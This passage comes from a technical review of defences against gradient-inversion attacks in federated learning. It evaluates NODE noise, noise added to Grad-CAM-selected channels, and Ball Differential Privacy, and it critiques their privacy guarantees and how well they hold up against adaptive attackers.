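The cosine of the angle between the original and protected gradients then stays constant. At a cosine of 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, and at 0.1 it is about ten times as long. As the gradient shrinks during training, the noise shrinks with it.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations across three simulated clients. The table shows the model's accuracy and the SSIM of reconstructions from CI-Net, a generative attack that did best on both datasets when no defence was used.

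| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10: SSIM | Chest X-rays: accuracy (%) | Chest X-rays: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 | 0.99 | 91.2 | 0.95 |
| Clipping and Gaussian noise, σ = 0.001 | 87.1 | 0.94 | 85.2 | 0.80 |
| Clipping and Gaussian noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.1 | 0.29 | 85.0 | 0.18 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3 | 0.24 | 89.8 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3 | 0.08 | 89.3 | 0.06 |

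At a cosine of 0.1, NODE reduced accuracy by about two points on each dataset and left almost nothing of the images recoverable. Ordinary noise reduced accuracy by about six points and protected the images less.

NODE's gain probably comes from scaling the noise to each gradient, rather than from placing the noise at a right angle to it. Wei and Liu scaled noise more crudely, by lowering it over the course of training. The right angle probably matters little because, in a network with about 11 million weights, random noise is already almost perpendicular to the gradient. The part along the gradient, which is removed, is only about 1/3,000 as long as the whole noise vector.

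That scaling breaks the formal guarantee. The researchers argue that NODE has the same privacy budget as ordinary private training if no image's gradient is much longer than the average gradient. But the protected gradient's length is a fixed multiple of the original's, so the server can calculate the original length exactly. It can then compute the gradient of any candidate image and check whether the length and angle fit. With exact arithmetic, a wrong candidate practically never passes. An attacker who knows the rest of the batch can therefore confirm a suspected image with near certainty, which no finite ε would allow. The check wouldn't help much in rebuilding an unknown image, because it adds only two equations.

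The proof also equates the total length of NODE's noise with the noise in a single entry of ordinary private training, but for 11 million weights the two differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The ordinary noise in the table gives no useful privacy guarantee either, since at σ = 0.004 one image can shift the gradient by 250 standard deviations.

The tests used five attacks, none of them adapted to NODE: DLG, iDLG, the attack of Geiping and colleagues, CI-Net and an attack with a diffusion model. A server operator who knows the defence can calculate the exact length of the noise, which an attacker needs to weigh the gradient against the prior. The operator could also train a network on gradients protected by NODE, as in *Learning to Invert*. The low SSIM scores are therefore good evidence that NODE resists today's standard attacks, but weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who knows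 about the defence.

### Noise in selected channels

Wang and Su (2026), in *TIP*, add noise to only part of the update. After ordinary local training, the client uses one image of each class and Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most for a prediction, to rank the channels in each convolutional layer. It converts the weight grids of the top 10% into frequencies, adds Gaussian noise to the high frequencies and converts the result back. The idea is that attackers need fine patterns, while classifiers rely mostly on coarse ones.

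On ten CIFAR-10 images, the attack of Geiping and colleagues reached an average SSIM of 0.37 without a defence, 0.02 with ordinary noise on all the weights and 0.01 with the targeted noise. The corresponding scores for a GAN-based attack were 0.57, 0.05 and 0.04. Under targeted noise, the PSNR was 9.9 decibels for the first attack and 11.2 for the second, about what a grey square scores. Wang and Su show accuracy only as a curve, which is higher with targeted noise than with ordinary noise throughout training.

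The focus on high frequencies may not explain why accuracy held up. The printed rule adds noise to every frequency whose squared distance from the centre of the grid is at least 0.25. With the centre as the rule calculates it, the smallest squared distance in a 3 by 3 grid is 0.5, so all nine frequencies receive noise. The software may round the centre differently, but that would leave only one of the nine frequencies without noise. More likely, accuracy held up because 90% of the channels had no noise.

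Those channels are also why the method has no differential-privacy guarantee. Wang and Su calculate the size of the noise from an ε of 5 per round, but a weight that the client sends without noise can reveal any difference between two images. The choice of channels also depends on the private images.

They didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. Standard attacks compare all the weights at once, so large noise in a tenth of the channels can be enough to mislead them. An attacker who knows about the noise could leave out the noisy channels, as Balunović and colleagues left out the layer that Soteria alters, or compare gradients by absolute difference, which a small share of badly wrong entries hardly affects.

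### Hiding only similar images

Less noise can still give a provable guarantee if the guarantee covers less. Differential privacy hides any image among all possible ones, including images that look nothing like it. In *Ball Differential Privacy*, Margaryan and Gupta (2026) hide a record only among those within a distance r of it. An attacker may learn roughly what kind of record it is, but can't reliably tell it from its close neighbours.

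The models studied are simple classifiers trained on embeddings, lists of numbers that a public network computes from each text or image, with Gaussian noise added to the finished model. The largest change one record can cause in these models is proportional to r, so halving r halves the noise. On seven benchmarks, with ε at 2 and r set to a typical distance between records of the same class, average accuracy was 0.6 to 36.5 percentage points higher than with standard differential privacy. An attacker fitted to the noise and choosing among ten nearby candidates did about equally well against both methods. The guarantee does not hide a record's class.

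The same approach could work with Laplacian noise, because the noise depends on the choice of neighbours only through the sensitivity. Applying it to gradients is harder because it requires a limit on how much a neural network's gradient can change between two similar images, and nobody has a usefully small limit for deep networks. Margaryan and Gupta avoid the problem by training simple convex models, whose response to a change in the data has a known limit.
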